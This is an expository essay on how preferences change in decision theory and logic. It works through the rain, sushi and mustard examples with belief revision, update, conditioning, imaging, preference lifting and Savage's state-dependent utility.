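# How preferences change when the world changes

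## What changes when the world changes

A woman wants to go for a walk on a fine afternoon. Then it starts to rain, and she no longer wants to go. Philosophers, logicians and economists call this a preference change, meaning that a person prefers one thing to another at one time and no longer does at a later time. The change in the weather clearly caused this one, but it is less clear what happened to her preferences. Perhaps she always liked sunny walks and disliked wet ones, and has only learned which she would get. Perhaps the same walk is worth less to her on a wet day. Or perhaps the rain has put her off walking. Decision theory, which studies how a rational agent chooses, can represent all of these descriptions, and so can the logic of belief and preference.

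*From Belief Change to Preference Change*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientists Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre, gives several other examples alongside the walk. Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, then learns that the cook used old fish and wants to leave it alone. Someone else tires of a favourite mustard, brand A, and starts to like brand B better. Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality, until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery and cares most about quality.

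The diner only learned that the fish was old, since it was just as old when she still wanted it. The rain was a change in the world. In the mustard case the eater changed, though the jar and everything the eater knows about it may have stayed the same. Alice's case is open to dispute, and Lang and van der Torre don't settle it. The answer depends on whether the person modeling the case counts the agent as part of the world.

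*From belief change to preference change* (Lang and van der Torre, 2007), an earlier version of the work, distinguished four kinds of preference change. Preferences may change because the agent has learned a new fact, because the world has changed, because the agent herself has changed, or "per se". The sushi example illustrates learning, the walk illustrates a changed world, and the mustard illustrates a changed agent. The 2008 paper has no example labelled "per se". The closest is a suggestion such as "Let's take a trip!", which leads the hearer to prefer the trip without telling her anything new about it.

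Lang and van der Torre worked out only the learning case in detail, because they thought it the most natural, and gave the rain example one short paragraph. Later writers remember them for the learning case. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, for example, lists their paper among studies of preference change prompted by a change in beliefs.

### Preferences, utilities and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it evaluates one item against another, while words like "good" evaluate an item alone. Logicians write preference as a relation over a set of alternatives. They usually start from "at least as good as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if she finds X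 at least as good as Y but not Y at least as good as X. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other.

Most theories also require the relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two alternatives, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.

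Real people's preferences are often not complete or transitive. In their 2023 survey *Preference Change*, the philosophers David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli doubt that anyone browsing a film service has a settled preference between every two films in the catalogue. As a case against transitivity, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. The best-known defence of transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences can keep losing money. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap, and after three swaps she will have the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

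Completeness and transitivity both affect what counts as a change of preference. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, she changes them just by making up her mind about two films she had never compared. If her preferences must be transitive, one change can force another. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Lane, who prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must also change how she ranks Britney against at least one of them.

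A utility function assigns numbers to alternatives so that one gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. The numbers become useful when she does not know what her choice will lead to. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 framework divides a decision into acts, states of the world and outcomes. The agent picks the act, the state of the world comprises the facts outside her control that affect the result, and the outcome is what she ends up with. People disagree about how finely to describe an outcome.

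Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the framework with the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Counting the effort of applying, being accepted has a utility of 20 and being rejected has a utility of −10. Not applying has a utility of 0. She thinks the university would accept her with probability 0.4, so the expected utility of applying, which is the probability-weighted average of the two results, is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sums up orthodox theory as a rule to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. By this rule, she should apply, since 2 is more than 0.

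Now she hears that competition is fierce this year and lowers the probability to 0.3. The expected utility of applying falls to 6 − 7 = −1, so she prefers to stay out, although her utilities of 20, −10 and 0 haven't changed. Her preference between the acts is a derived preference, which results from her ranking of outcomes together with her beliefs, so a change in either can reverse it.

Savage's agent ranks outcomes and, through them, acts, but she has no preferences about the state of the world itself. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which preferences range over propositions instead, meaning anything that might be true. In his framework, a person can prefer that it stay dry even when she isn't deciding whether to go for a walk. But because the framework treats all preferences as one kind, it takes extra work to distinguish a ranking of outcomes from a derived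 preference.

### How the sushi preference reverses

Lang and van der Torre make the same point about the sushi without using numbers. They start from complete worlds, descriptions that settle every fact the model can express. There are two such facts, whether the diner eats and whether the fish is fresh, so there are four worlds. The diner ranks them twice, once by how much she would like them and once by how plausible she finds them.

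| World | Place in her ranking | Plausibility before she learns | Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats, the fish is fresh | best | high | low |
| She does not eat, the fish is fresh | middle | high | low |
| She does not eat, the fish is old | middle | low | high |
| She eats, the fish is old | worst | low | high |

"Eating" covers two of these worlds, the best and the worst, so the ranking of worlds does not settle on its own whether eating is better than not eating. Eating is better if we compare the best world on each side, and worse if we compare the worst. If every world on one side must be better than every world on the other, neither option is better. Lang and van der Torre point out that there is no standard way to derive a preference between sets of worlds from a preference between worlds.

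The diner's preference depends on her beliefs, because she compares the most plausible world in which she eats with the most plausible world in which she does not. At first the fish is fresh in both worlds, and she would rather eat fresh sushi than go without. After she learns about the fish, the most plausible worlds are ones in which it is old, and she would rather go without than eat it. Her preference between eating and not eating reverses, but her ranking of the four worlds stays the same. She would still most like to eat fresh sushi, but she now finds it hard to believe that this sushi is fresh.

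They add in a note that expected utility gives the same result. Suppose that eating fresh sushi is worth 10 to her, eating old sushi −20 and not eating 0. Then eating is better than not eating as long as she thinks the fish is more than two-thirds likely to be fresh. Eating has an expected utility of 8.5 if she puts that probability at 0.95, and −18.5 if she puts it at 0.05.

All this assumes that the model can express freshness. If its language could describe only eating or not eating, there would be two worlds, and the diner's ranking of them would flip. Lang and van der Torre concede that whether preferences over worlds change depends partly on how much detail the language has.

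### The rain, and when she notices it

They treat the walk in nearly the same way. The woman prefers a walk in the sun to staying in, and staying in to a walk in the rain. Her ranking is the same before and after the rain starts. The rain changes only the world "and of course the agent's belief" about it. On their account, the formal difference from the sushi case is that her belief changes by update, which tracks changes in the world, while the diner's changed by revision, which takes in new information about a world that has not changed.

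It is safe enough to assume that someone standing on her doorstep will change her preference when it starts to rain. But the rain starting, her noticing it and her preference changing are separate events, and any of them can happen without the others.

Suppose the rain starts at two o'clock, but the curtains are shut and nobody in the house notices. The woman still wants her walk and looks for her shoes, although she ranks a walk in the rain below staying in. Her preference changes only at three, when she opens the door and sees the rain. Like the diner, she learns of something that was already true. If the sky had been clear but she had mistaken the spray of a neighbour's hose for rain, she would also have given up the walk. A woman who likes the rain could notice it at once and still want to go. In each case, the weather affects the person's preference for going out only through what she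 believes about it, and the effect of that belief depends on what she likes.

The mustard does not fit this pattern, because there may be no fact about the mustard for the eater to discover. Lang and van der Torre describe the case as a change in her tastes, and they allow that an event she has undergone may have caused it. Such an event could change what she likes without her knowing that it happened. So a change that nobody notices can leave a preference as it was, as with the rain behind the curtains, or can alter it without first changing a belief.

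Alice's case is harder to classify. In *Changing for the Better* (2008), a doctoral thesis by the logician Fenrong Liu, Alice is buying a house and considers cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. She prefers whichever house is better on the first of these where they differ. After the lottery she puts quality first, which Liu classes as a change in priorities. Liu contrasts this with a change in preference that comes from a change in belief. In that example, which leaves out quality, Alice prefers the second of two houses because she has reason to think it is cheap and knows nothing about the price of the first. Then she reads in a newspaper that the first is also cheap. Since the houses are now equal on cost, she prefers the first for its better neighbourhood, though her order of priorities hasn't changed.

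However, Liu's example blurs this contrast, because a house does well on cost if its price is within Alice's budget. Once she has ten million dollars in the bank, presumably every house on her list is within her budget, so all of them do equally well on cost, and quality decides even under her old order of priorities. One can therefore say either that the money changed what Alice cares about or that it changed only her budget. The choice depends on whether her bank account counts as part of the agent or part of the world, which is Lang and van der Torre's question about the boundary between the two.

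### Three views and four questions

There are three ways to explain why an agent who preferred a walk now prefers to stay in because of the rain. On the fixed-ranking view, which Lang and van der Torre take of the walk, the agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same and only her beliefs change, so her new preference is derived from that ranking and her new beliefs. On the state-dependent view, the same outcome can be worth different amounts in different states of the world, and an hour's walk is worth less in the rain. On the changed-ranking view, some events change the ranking itself, so the agent orders the same outcomes differently for some reason other than a new belief.

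The views differ first in what they count as an outcome. Someone who treats a wet walk and a dry walk as two outcomes can keep the same ranking when the weather changes, but someone who treats them as a single outcome, a walk, has to let its value or its place in the ranking change.

They also disagree about whether a change in the world differs from new information about it. "It is raining" was false at noon and true at three, but "it rains at 3 pm" specifies a time, so it never changes from false to true. A person who thinks in dated statements might describe the whole afternoon as learning about a fixed course of events.

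The woman stays at home on all three views, so an observer who sees only that she stays cannot tell which view is right about what has changed.

The last question is how to choose when one expects a change. A shopper might find brand A at half price today but expect to be tired of it by spring. She has to decide whether to base the number of jars she buys on her present taste or her later one.

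## The view that only beliefs change

On the fixed-ranking view, seeing the rain changes only the woman's probability of rain, not how much she likes any of the outcomes. Suppose a sunny walk is worth 2 to her, staying in 1 and a wet walk 0. At noon she puts the chance of rain at 10%, so going out has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, against 1 for staying in, and she wants to go. Once she sees the rain, going out is worth 0 and staying in is still worth 1, so she wants to stay.

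With these numbers, she switches when the chance of rain passes one half. If the forecast said 40%, going out would still be worth 1.2, but at 60% it would be worth 0.8, and she would give up the walk before any rain fell. The switching point depends on how much she dislikes getting wet, as well as on how she ranks the three outcomes. If she had just been ill and a wet walk was worth −20, going out at a 10% chance of rain would be worth 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and she would not have wanted to go in the first place.

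At noon she could already have told a friend that she would stay in if it rained. That answer would have come from the same ranking that made her want to go out, so she didn't need a new one when the rain came. If the rain stops at four, she will want to go out again. Anyone who thinks the rain changed her ranking has to add that the end of the rain changed it back to exactly what it was. On the fixed-ranking view, only her beliefs about the weather change.

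Lang and van der Torre argue more generally that whatever changes an agent's mind usually reaches her through observation or other people, and so affects her beliefs first. They also think we can reasonably study how beliefs change without asking what the agent wants, but generally can't study how her preferences change without asking what she believes.

This does not prove that the rain leaves her ranking unchanged, because seeing it could change both her beliefs and her tastes. But a change in belief is enough to explain why she stays in, provided that a sunny walk and a wet walk count as different outcomes. A defender of the view still needs an account of how her beliefs change. Logicians have two, revision and update, and an agent with a fixed ranking can end up with opposite preferences depending on which one she follows.

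### Revision and update

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials. They represent an agent's beliefs by a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from its members. We can also picture K as the set of complete worlds she has not ruled out, since she believes a sentence exactly when it is true in all of them. When she accepts a new sentence, F, she moves to a new belief set, K ∗ F. The theory gives postulates that K ∗ F must satisfy, but these do not fully determine its contents. The guiding idea is that she should accept F and otherwise change her beliefs as little as possible.

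An agent can revise her beliefs by ordering all the worlds by plausibility, with the ones she has not ruled out tied at the top, and then keeping the most plausible of those in which F is true. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proved in 1991 that a method of revision satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if it works this way. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis 2021) sets out this result alongside its counterpart for update. If F is true in some of the worlds that the agent had not ruled out, she keeps those worlds and drops the rest.

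Keller and Winslett noticed in 1985 that some changes of belief do not work this way, and Katsuno and Mendelzon developed a theory of these changes in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they can describe update, in which beliefs follow a change in the world. Most changes to databases are updates. For example, when a clerk raises Joe's salary by 5%, the record changes because Joe's pay has changed, not because the old figure was wrong.

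To update on F, an agent takes each world she considers possible and finds the nearest worlds where F is true, meaning those that differ from it as little as possible. Together, the worlds she finds are the ones she now considers possible. She needs a separate ordering for each starting world, because a world that is near one may be far from another. Every world is nearest to itself, so she keeps any world where F is already true. On Winslett's measure, one world is nearer than another if the basic facts on which it differs from the starting world are some, but not all, of those on which the other differs.

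In Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, which Aravanis retells, an observer at the door of a badly lit room knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and can't tell which. She instructs a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table. When the robot has finished, the book is not on the table. This is consistent with her earlier beliefs, so if she revises her beliefs, she keeps only the possibility that the magazine was on the table from the start. She is then certain that the magazine is on the table, although she has learned only that the robot followed her instruction.

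If she updates instead, she changes each of the two worlds so that the book is on the floor. The magazine is on the table in one and on the floor in the other, so she still doesn't know where it is.

The two theories share several postulates. After either kind of change, the agent believes F, her new beliefs don't depend on how she words F, and she believes only what follows from K together with F. The theories' main differences are below, where K ⋄ F is the result of updating K with F, and G is a further sentence.

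| Situation | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| F is compatible with K | K ∗ F contains all of K | K ⋄ F is sure to contain all of K only if F was already in K |
| G is compatible with what she believes after F | If she accepts F and G together, she believes everything that follows from K ∗ F and G | The same is sure to hold only if K leaves a single world open, and only in a stronger version of the theory |
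| K leaves several worlds open | No matching postulate | She believes only what she would believe after updating each of those worlds by F |
| K is contradictory | K ∗ F is consistent if F is | K ⋄ F stays contradictory |

The revision postulate in the first row causes the trouble with the magazine, because it requires the observer to keep her belief that only one of the two things is on the table. That belief was true before the robot acted, but she has no reason to think it is still true. The stronger version of update in the second row requires an agent to be able to compare any two worlds for nearness, while Katsuno and Mendelzon's basic version allows pairs she can't compare.

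### Conditioning and imaging

The agent needs probabilities, not just a list of open worlds, to calculate an expected utility. Conditioning is the probabilistic form of revision. She gives probability zero to every world in which F is false and divides the probability of each remaining world by the probability F had before. The probabilities of the remaining worlds then add up to one and keep the same ratios to each other.

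Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider a patient who may show no, partial or complete improvement. Suppose a doctor gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then hears that the patient is responding. She rules out the first outcome and divides the other two probabilities by 0.5, which gives 0.6 for partial and 0.4 for complete improvement. Partial improvement remains one and a half times as likely as complete improvement.

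Dominiak and colleagues study agents who consider all the probabilities that fit what they have heard and choose those closest to the ones they had before. For a large family of distance measures, such an agent conditions on an event when told that it has happened. So conditioning is a way of changing one's beliefs as little as possible, if we measure the change over the whole set of probabilities at once.

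Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described in the 1970s, calculates the change world by world. The agent moves the probability of each world in which F is false to the nearest world in which F is true. A world in which F is already true keeps its old probability and gains any that is moved to it. If two worlds in which F is true are equally near, the agent also needs a rule for dividing the probability between them.

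Suppose the doctor has heard nothing about the patient but has added a second drug, which produces partial improvement in anyone who would otherwise have shown none and does nothing for anyone else. The 0.5 probability she had given to no improvement moves to partial improvement, which rises to 0.8, while complete improvement stays at 0.2. In both cases she is certain that the patient is responding, but she is twice as confident of complete improvement if she learned this from a report as she is if she ensured it by adding the drug.

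An agent can also use imaging to give a positive probability to a world she had ruled out. She can't do this by conditioning, because a probability of zero stays zero when divided.

### The two rooms

*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which this matters. An agent stands outside two unconnected rooms, A and B. Each room has a light that comes on when something moves inside and stays on until somebody switches it off by hand. The agent believes that the lights are either both on or both off.

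In one version, she is certain that nobody has entered either room, and a camera in room B sends her a snapshot showing that the light there is on. She concludes that the light in room A is on too. In the other version, she watches a robot go into room B. The robot can't switch a light off, so the light in B must now be on. But if both lights were off before, the light in A is still off, so she can't tell whether it is on.

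Bonanno's agent has beliefs but no probabilities. If we suppose she initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely, she updates by conditioning when she sees the snapshot and by imaging when she sees the robot.

| World | At the start | After the snapshot | After the robot enters B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only A's light on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B's light on | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
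| Both lights off | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The two cases differ in where she moves the probability of one half that she gave to both lights being off. After the snapshot, she rules out that world and moves its probability to the only other world she thought possible. After the robot goes in, she moves it to the world that differs only in having B's light on, although she had already ruled that world out.

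Bonanno represents this with a function that picks out the nearest worlds with B's light on. In the camera case, the nearest such world to the one with both lights off is the one with both on, because an agent who revises gives priority to worlds she already thought possible. In the robot case, it is the one with only B's light on. Because the same framework covers both cases, Bonanno concludes that revision and update are much more alike than people usually suppose.

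We can give her a decision, which Bonanno's example does not include. She can make a trip to switch off the light in room A. The trip itself counts as −3, and switching off the light adds 4 if it is on and nothing if it is already off. Staying where she is counts as 0. After the snapshot, she is sure that A's light is on, so the trip is worth 4 − 3 = +1 and she prefers to go. After the robot has gone in, she gives A's light a probability of ½ of being on, so the trip is worth ½ × 4 − 3 = −1 and she prefers to stay. Her preferences between going and staying are opposite in the two cases, although in both she has accepted the same sentence, "the light in room B is on", and ranks the outcomes in the same order: a useful trip, staying, a wasted trip.

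The trip was also worth −1 at the start, when A's light was on with probability one half, so only the snapshot, not the robot, reverses her preference. The trip is worth making only if she is more than three-quarters sure that A's light is on. To predict what she will do, a defender of the fixed-ranking view has to know how she ranks the outcomes, which sentence she has accepted, and how she came to believe it.

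The −1 also depends on what we count as nearest. Aravanis proves that some methods of update satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates and still give the odd result about the magazine. In the two rooms, an agent could satisfy the postulates and treat "both on" as the world nearest to "both off", as though the robot had also changed the light in the other room. To exclude such cases, Aravanis adds a requirement of relevance, under which an update must not change any fact unrelated to the new sentence. This is plausible for two lights with separate switches. If the lights shared a circuit, the agent would have to know about the wiring before she could say which world was nearest.

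In the walk example, it makes no difference whether the woman conditions or images, because she is certain of the rain either way and cares about nothing else that might go with it. If she were also wondering whether to take in the washing at her mother's house across town, the choice between the two methods could matter a great deal, as it does with the light in room A.

### From plausible worlds to preferences

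Like their sushi example, Lang and van der Torre's general model orders worlds once by plausibility and once by preference. Each ordering compares every pair of worlds and allows ties. When the agent learns something, she revises only the plausibility ordering. The preference ordering is fixed by definition, so the model can show how much a fixed preference ordering can explain, but not that real agents have one.

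Logicians use the term "lifting" for the step from a ranking of worlds to a preference between propositions. Lang and van der Torre name the three ways of comparing eating with not eating. The diner compares the best world on each side under the optimistic rule, and the worst world on each side under the pessimistic rule. Under the strong rule, she prefers one side only if every world in it is better than every world in the other. She has no preference under any of the rules if one side contains no worlds.

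They reject a weaker rule, under which one set of worlds is preferred to another if some world in the first is better than some world in the second. A diner who followed this rule would prefer eating to not eating, because eating fresh sushi is better than going without, but would also prefer not eating to eating, because going without is better than eating old fish.

She applies the rule only to plausible worlds, which she can select in two ways. In the sushi example, she takes the most plausible worlds where she eats and the most plausible worlds where she doesn't, a method Lang and van der Torre had proposed earlier with Emil Weydert. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, instead takes the most plausible worlds overall and divides them into those where she eats and those where she doesn't. Both methods give the same result if she regards both options as open. But if she is certain that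 she will eat, she eats in all of the most plausible worlds, so under Boutilier's method she has no worlds to compare them with, and therefore no preference. Three rules and two ways to select worlds give six accounts of what it means to prefer a proposition.

Lang and van der Torre then ask when a preference survives new information. For example, they examine whether an agent who wants something to be true still prefers it after learning that it is true. She does under all three lifting rules with Lang and van der Torre's own method of selecting worlds, provided that the revision doesn't change the relative plausibility of any two worlds in which the new sentence is true, or of any two in which it is false. The most plausible worlds of each kind then stay the same, and her preference depends only on those, so it can't change.

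They give an abstract counterexample for a method of revision that breaks the second condition. In everyday terms, suppose a traveller can't remember whether she packed her umbrella. It is heavy, so she would most like to be without it on a dry day. But she expects bad luck, so she thinks the day will be dry if she packed it and rainy if she left it at home. She prefers carrying it on a dry day to being caught without it in the rain, so she hopes that she packed it.

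Then she finds the umbrella in her bag. Suppose she revises her beliefs so drastically that all the worlds without the umbrella become equally implausible, so a dry day without it is now as plausible as a wet one. If she follows the optimistic rule, she considers the best of these worlds, the dry day, and wishes she had left the umbrella at home. She stops wanting the umbrella when she learns that she has it, only because she changed how plausible she finds worlds that she does not believe in, relative to one another.

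The other property is that having a belief confirmed should not change an agent's preference about doing something, if whether she does it is still open. A diner who wants to eat the fish and believes it is fresh will still want to eat it when the cook confirms that it is. On Lang and van der Torre's method, the property holds for all three lifting rules if the most plausible worlds stay the same whenever the agent learns something that is true in all of them. The property can fail if the diner had already ruled out not eating the fish, because she might then reorder the less plausible worlds in which she does not eat it.

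News that contradicts none of a person's beliefs can also change a preference. Another of Lang and van der Torre's counterexamples fits a guest who expects to go to a party and has no idea whether her former husband will be there. From best to worst, she ranks going and not finding him there, staying away from a party he attends, going and meeting him, and missing a party that he missed too. She prefers going under both the optimistic rule and the pessimistic rule. Then she hears that he is coming, and she prefers to stay away. The news did not contradict anything she believed, because she had no view about whether he would come. Lang and van der Torre prove that a preference survives information of this kind, but only for the strong rule, under which she had no preference before the news.

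### What update does not provide

Lang and van der Torre class the rain as a case of update, but they work out only revision. We can't simply substitute update, because their model needs a new plausibility ordering of all the worlds after each change. As Aravanis describes them, AGM revision and Katsuno and Mendelzon's update both take a belief set and a sentence and return another belief set. The new belief set determines which worlds the agent leaves open, but not how she orders the worlds she has ruled out.

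Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl had already dealt with the problem for revision. They extended AGM to agents who revise many times and so need a full ordering at each step. *Dynamics of Beliefs* describes their proposal as convincing. The conditions in the umbrella example, which keep worlds in their relative order, come from their work. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update contain no similar conditions.

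After the woman updates her beliefs, she can still decide about her walk. It is raining in every world she leaves open, but she is out walking in some and at home in others, and she prefers to be at home. She presumably also wishes it were dry. To represent that preference, we would have to compare the most plausible rainy worlds with the most plausible dry ones, but her new belief set contains no dry worlds and does not show which ones she finds most plausible. On Boutilier's method, she would have no preference between rain and sunshine, which is absurd when the rain has just made her give up her walk.

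An obvious repair is to move every world, including those she found implausible, to its nearest rainy version and let it keep its degree of plausibility. This orders the rainy worlds but leaves the dry worlds unranked, since every world moves to a rainy one. We could put the dry worlds below the rainy ones in their old order, but neither the postulates of update nor the idea of nearness supports that extra assumption.

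Imaging on rain, like conditioning on it, leaves the dry worlds with a probability of zero, so calculating the expected utility of a dry afternoon involves dividing by zero.

She would also need the missing ordering if she found out that she had been wrong. If the "rain" turned out to be spray from a hose, she would have to revise her beliefs and return to dry worlds she had just ruled out. She can use update to follow successive changes in the weather, but not to retract her belief in a change that never happened.

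The fixed-ranking view therefore has a much more complete theory for the diner, who learned a fact, than for the woman whose world changed. The gap is in the theory of how her beliefs change. It is not evidence that the rain altered her ranking, and she still puts the sunny walk first.

### When the lifting rule changes

So far, an agent's preferences have changed only because her beliefs did, while the lifting rule stayed the same. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang 2026), the rule changes and the ranking of worlds stays fixed.

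The logician Xiaochen Chang starts from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease affects 600 people, and there are two possible programmes. With one, 200 people will certainly survive. With the other, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will survive and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. People tended to choose the certain programme when the experimenters described both by how many people would survive, and the gamble when they described the same programmes by how many would die.

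Chang assumes that everyone ranks the results in the same order under both descriptions, with 600 survivors best, 200 next and none worst. The description changes only how people compare the programmes. When they read about deaths, they essentially follow the optimistic rule. They compare the best results and prefer the gamble, because 600 survivors are better than 200. When they read about survival, they essentially follow the pessimistic rule, comparing the worst results and preferring the certain programme because 200 survivors are better than none.

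Chang proves that we can't describe the same behaviour as a change in the ranking of worlds with the rule held fixed. The proof assumes that the lifting rule agrees with the ranking of worlds when each set contains only one world, so that comparing "certainly 200 survivors" with "certainly none" is just comparing the two results. Suppose that one rule, applied to some altered ranking, orders every pair of sets the same way as another rule applied to the original ranking. The two orderings then agree on sets with one member each, so the two rankings are the same, and therefore the two rules are the same as well.

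If we assume that people always compare the worst results, we can explain the choice of the gamble in the disease example only by saying that they rank no survivors above 200. But people with that ranking would also let everyone die when they could save 200 for certain, and nobody thinks that the wording of a question would make people do that.

The choice of rule can also affect whether an agent's preferences are transitive. Chang examines many lifting rules and finds that several do not preserve transitivity even when the ranking of worlds is perfectly orderly. One of them counts a set as at least as good as another if some world in it is at least as good as some world in the other. Under this rule, a walk in uncertain weather is at least as good as a walk in certain sunshine, because it might be sunny. Staying in is at least as good as a walk in uncertain weather, because it might rain.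 But staying in is not at least as good as a walk in certain sunshine.

Chang's theorem distinguishes a change of rule from a change of ranking, but not from a change of belief, because the logic does not assign plausibility or probability to worlds. Someone who thinks only beliefs change could reply that people who read the description in terms of deaths come to think the gamble is more likely to succeed. This is hard to accept in the disease case, where both descriptions state the same odds, but easier in ordinary conversation, where a speaker's wording is often a clue to what they know.

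Suppose the forecast gives the woman a 10% chance of rain, and a friend who has read the same forecast tells her either that she will probably have sun or that she could get soaked. If she thinks about the best case after the first remark, she compares 2 for the walk with 1 for staying in, and goes out. If she thinks about the worst case after the second, she compares 0 with 1 and stays in. She may have taken the friend's tone as a sign of worse weather, in which case her beliefs have changed. But if she still puts the chance of rain at 10%, neither her beliefs nor her ranking can explain the difference. An expected utility maximiser would go out after either remark, since the walk has an expected utility of 1.8 and staying in is worth 1.

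## The view that the worth of an outcome depends on the state of the world

On the state-dependent view, a walk in the sun and a walk in the rain are the same outcome, but that outcome is worth more to the woman when the weather is dry. Economists developed this view largely in response to Savage, whose theory assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world.

### Savage's two axioms

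Savage treats an act as a function from states to outcomes, which he calls consequences. He proves that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, she chooses as though she had a probability p(s) for each state s and a utility u(x) for each outcome x. With a finite list of states, the expected utility of an act f is the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over all the states. A state affects this sum through its probability and the outcome the act leads to in that state, but it doesn't affect how much that outcome is worth.

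The axioms that require outcomes to be ranked the same way in every state are the third and fourth, P3 and P4. A constant act has the same outcome in every state, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) suggests thinking of it as a gift rather than a bet. If the agent prefers x to y as a gift, P3 requires her to prefer x to y given any event that is not null. An event is null if she is indifferent between all acts given that event.

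Suppose an agent would rather win $100 if E happens than if F happens. P4 requires her to prefer betting on E for a prize of $10 too, or for any other prize she would like to win. Savage needs this because he infers beliefs from bets. If the agent bet on E for a large prize and on F for a small one, he couldn't say which event she thought more likely.

Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, give an example that poses a problem for these axioms. Someone who lives where it is usually freezing prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt, but would prefer the shirt if the temperature rose sharply, so any single ranking of the two would be wrong in one kind of weather.

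P3 can seem hard to deny because, given Savage's first two axioms, it is equivalent to a dominance principle, on which an agent should reject an act if another act has a better outcome in every state. But "better" here means higher in her ranking of gifts. Suppose the person in the cold place can choose a coat or a shirt, and her choice will arrive only if there is a heatwave. She ranks the coat higher as a gift, so under the principle she should pick the coat.

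### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a more serious case in a 1971 letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* in an appendix to a chapter by the economist Jacques Drèze. As Karni and colleagues summarise it, a man's wife, whom he loves very much, falls ill and needs a dangerous operation. He can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. He may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him if she died.

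Suppose $100 has a utility of 100 to him if she lives and 0 if she dies. The bet on her survival has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. He is equally likely to win the coin bet, but she will be dead in half the cases where he wins, so its expected utility is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Aumann concluded that states and consequences are so mixed up in this case that nothing in it has the same value in every state, as a consequence in Savage's sense must.

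According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the outcomes. The man might end up with "$100 and the operation has succeeded" or "$100 and the operation has failed", and each of these can have a fixed value. A defender of the fixed-ranking view says the same about sunny and wet walks. Writing the state into the outcome removes the conflict with the axioms, but Savage's agent must then also rank impossible acts, such as one that leads to "$100 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

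Baccelli keeps sums of money as the outcomes and works out how the husband, Mr Smith, might break each axiom. In one version, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died. The operation has an even chance of success, and a sum of x dollars is worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. Let E be an event that has a probability of one tenth and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, a bet on E is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on E. For a prize of $9, the bet on E is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, so he bets on her death. He breaks P4 because his choice of bet depends on the size of the prize, even though he prefers more money to less whether she lives or dies.

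In another version, Mr Smith would give up worldly things and devote himself to prayer if his wife died, so x dollars would then be worth −x to him. Her operation has a two-thirds chance of success, so a gift of one dollar has an expected worth of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, and he would accept it now. But given that she dies, he would rather not have it, so his preferences violate P3 but not P4.

It is hard to call either man irrational. As Baccelli points out, P4 allows an agent any attitude to risk but requires it to be the same in every state, and a widower can rationally be less bold than he was when he was married. The axioms do allow some kinds of state-dependence. If every sum of money gave a man half as much utility once he was widowed, his preferences would still satisfy both axioms. This is one reason we cannot separate an agent's probabilities from her utilities by looking at her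 choices alone.

### One utility function, several rankings

A state-dependent utility function, u(x, s), assigns a number to an outcome x in a state s. The expected utility of an act f is the sum of p(s) × u(f(s), s) over all states, so the state can affect the worth of an outcome as well as its probability. The function also ranks outcomes within each state, with x above y in state s if u(x, s) is greater than u(y, s).

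| Outcome | Worth when dry | Worth in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2 | 0 |
| Staying in | 1 | 1 |

In the first column the walk ranks above staying in, and in the second it ranks below. When it starts to rain, the woman moves from the first ranking to the second, and she moves back when it stops. She already had both rankings at noon, so she doesn't form a new one. The function u is the same all afternoon.

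Her choice still depends on the probabilities she assigns to the two columns, and those probabilities change only when she notices the rain. The state-dependent view therefore needs an account of belief as much as the fixed-ranking view does.

As on the fixed-ranking view, rankings alone don't determine what she should do when she is unsure of the weather. To choose at noon, she also has to compare how much better the walk is if it's dry with how much worse it is if it rains.

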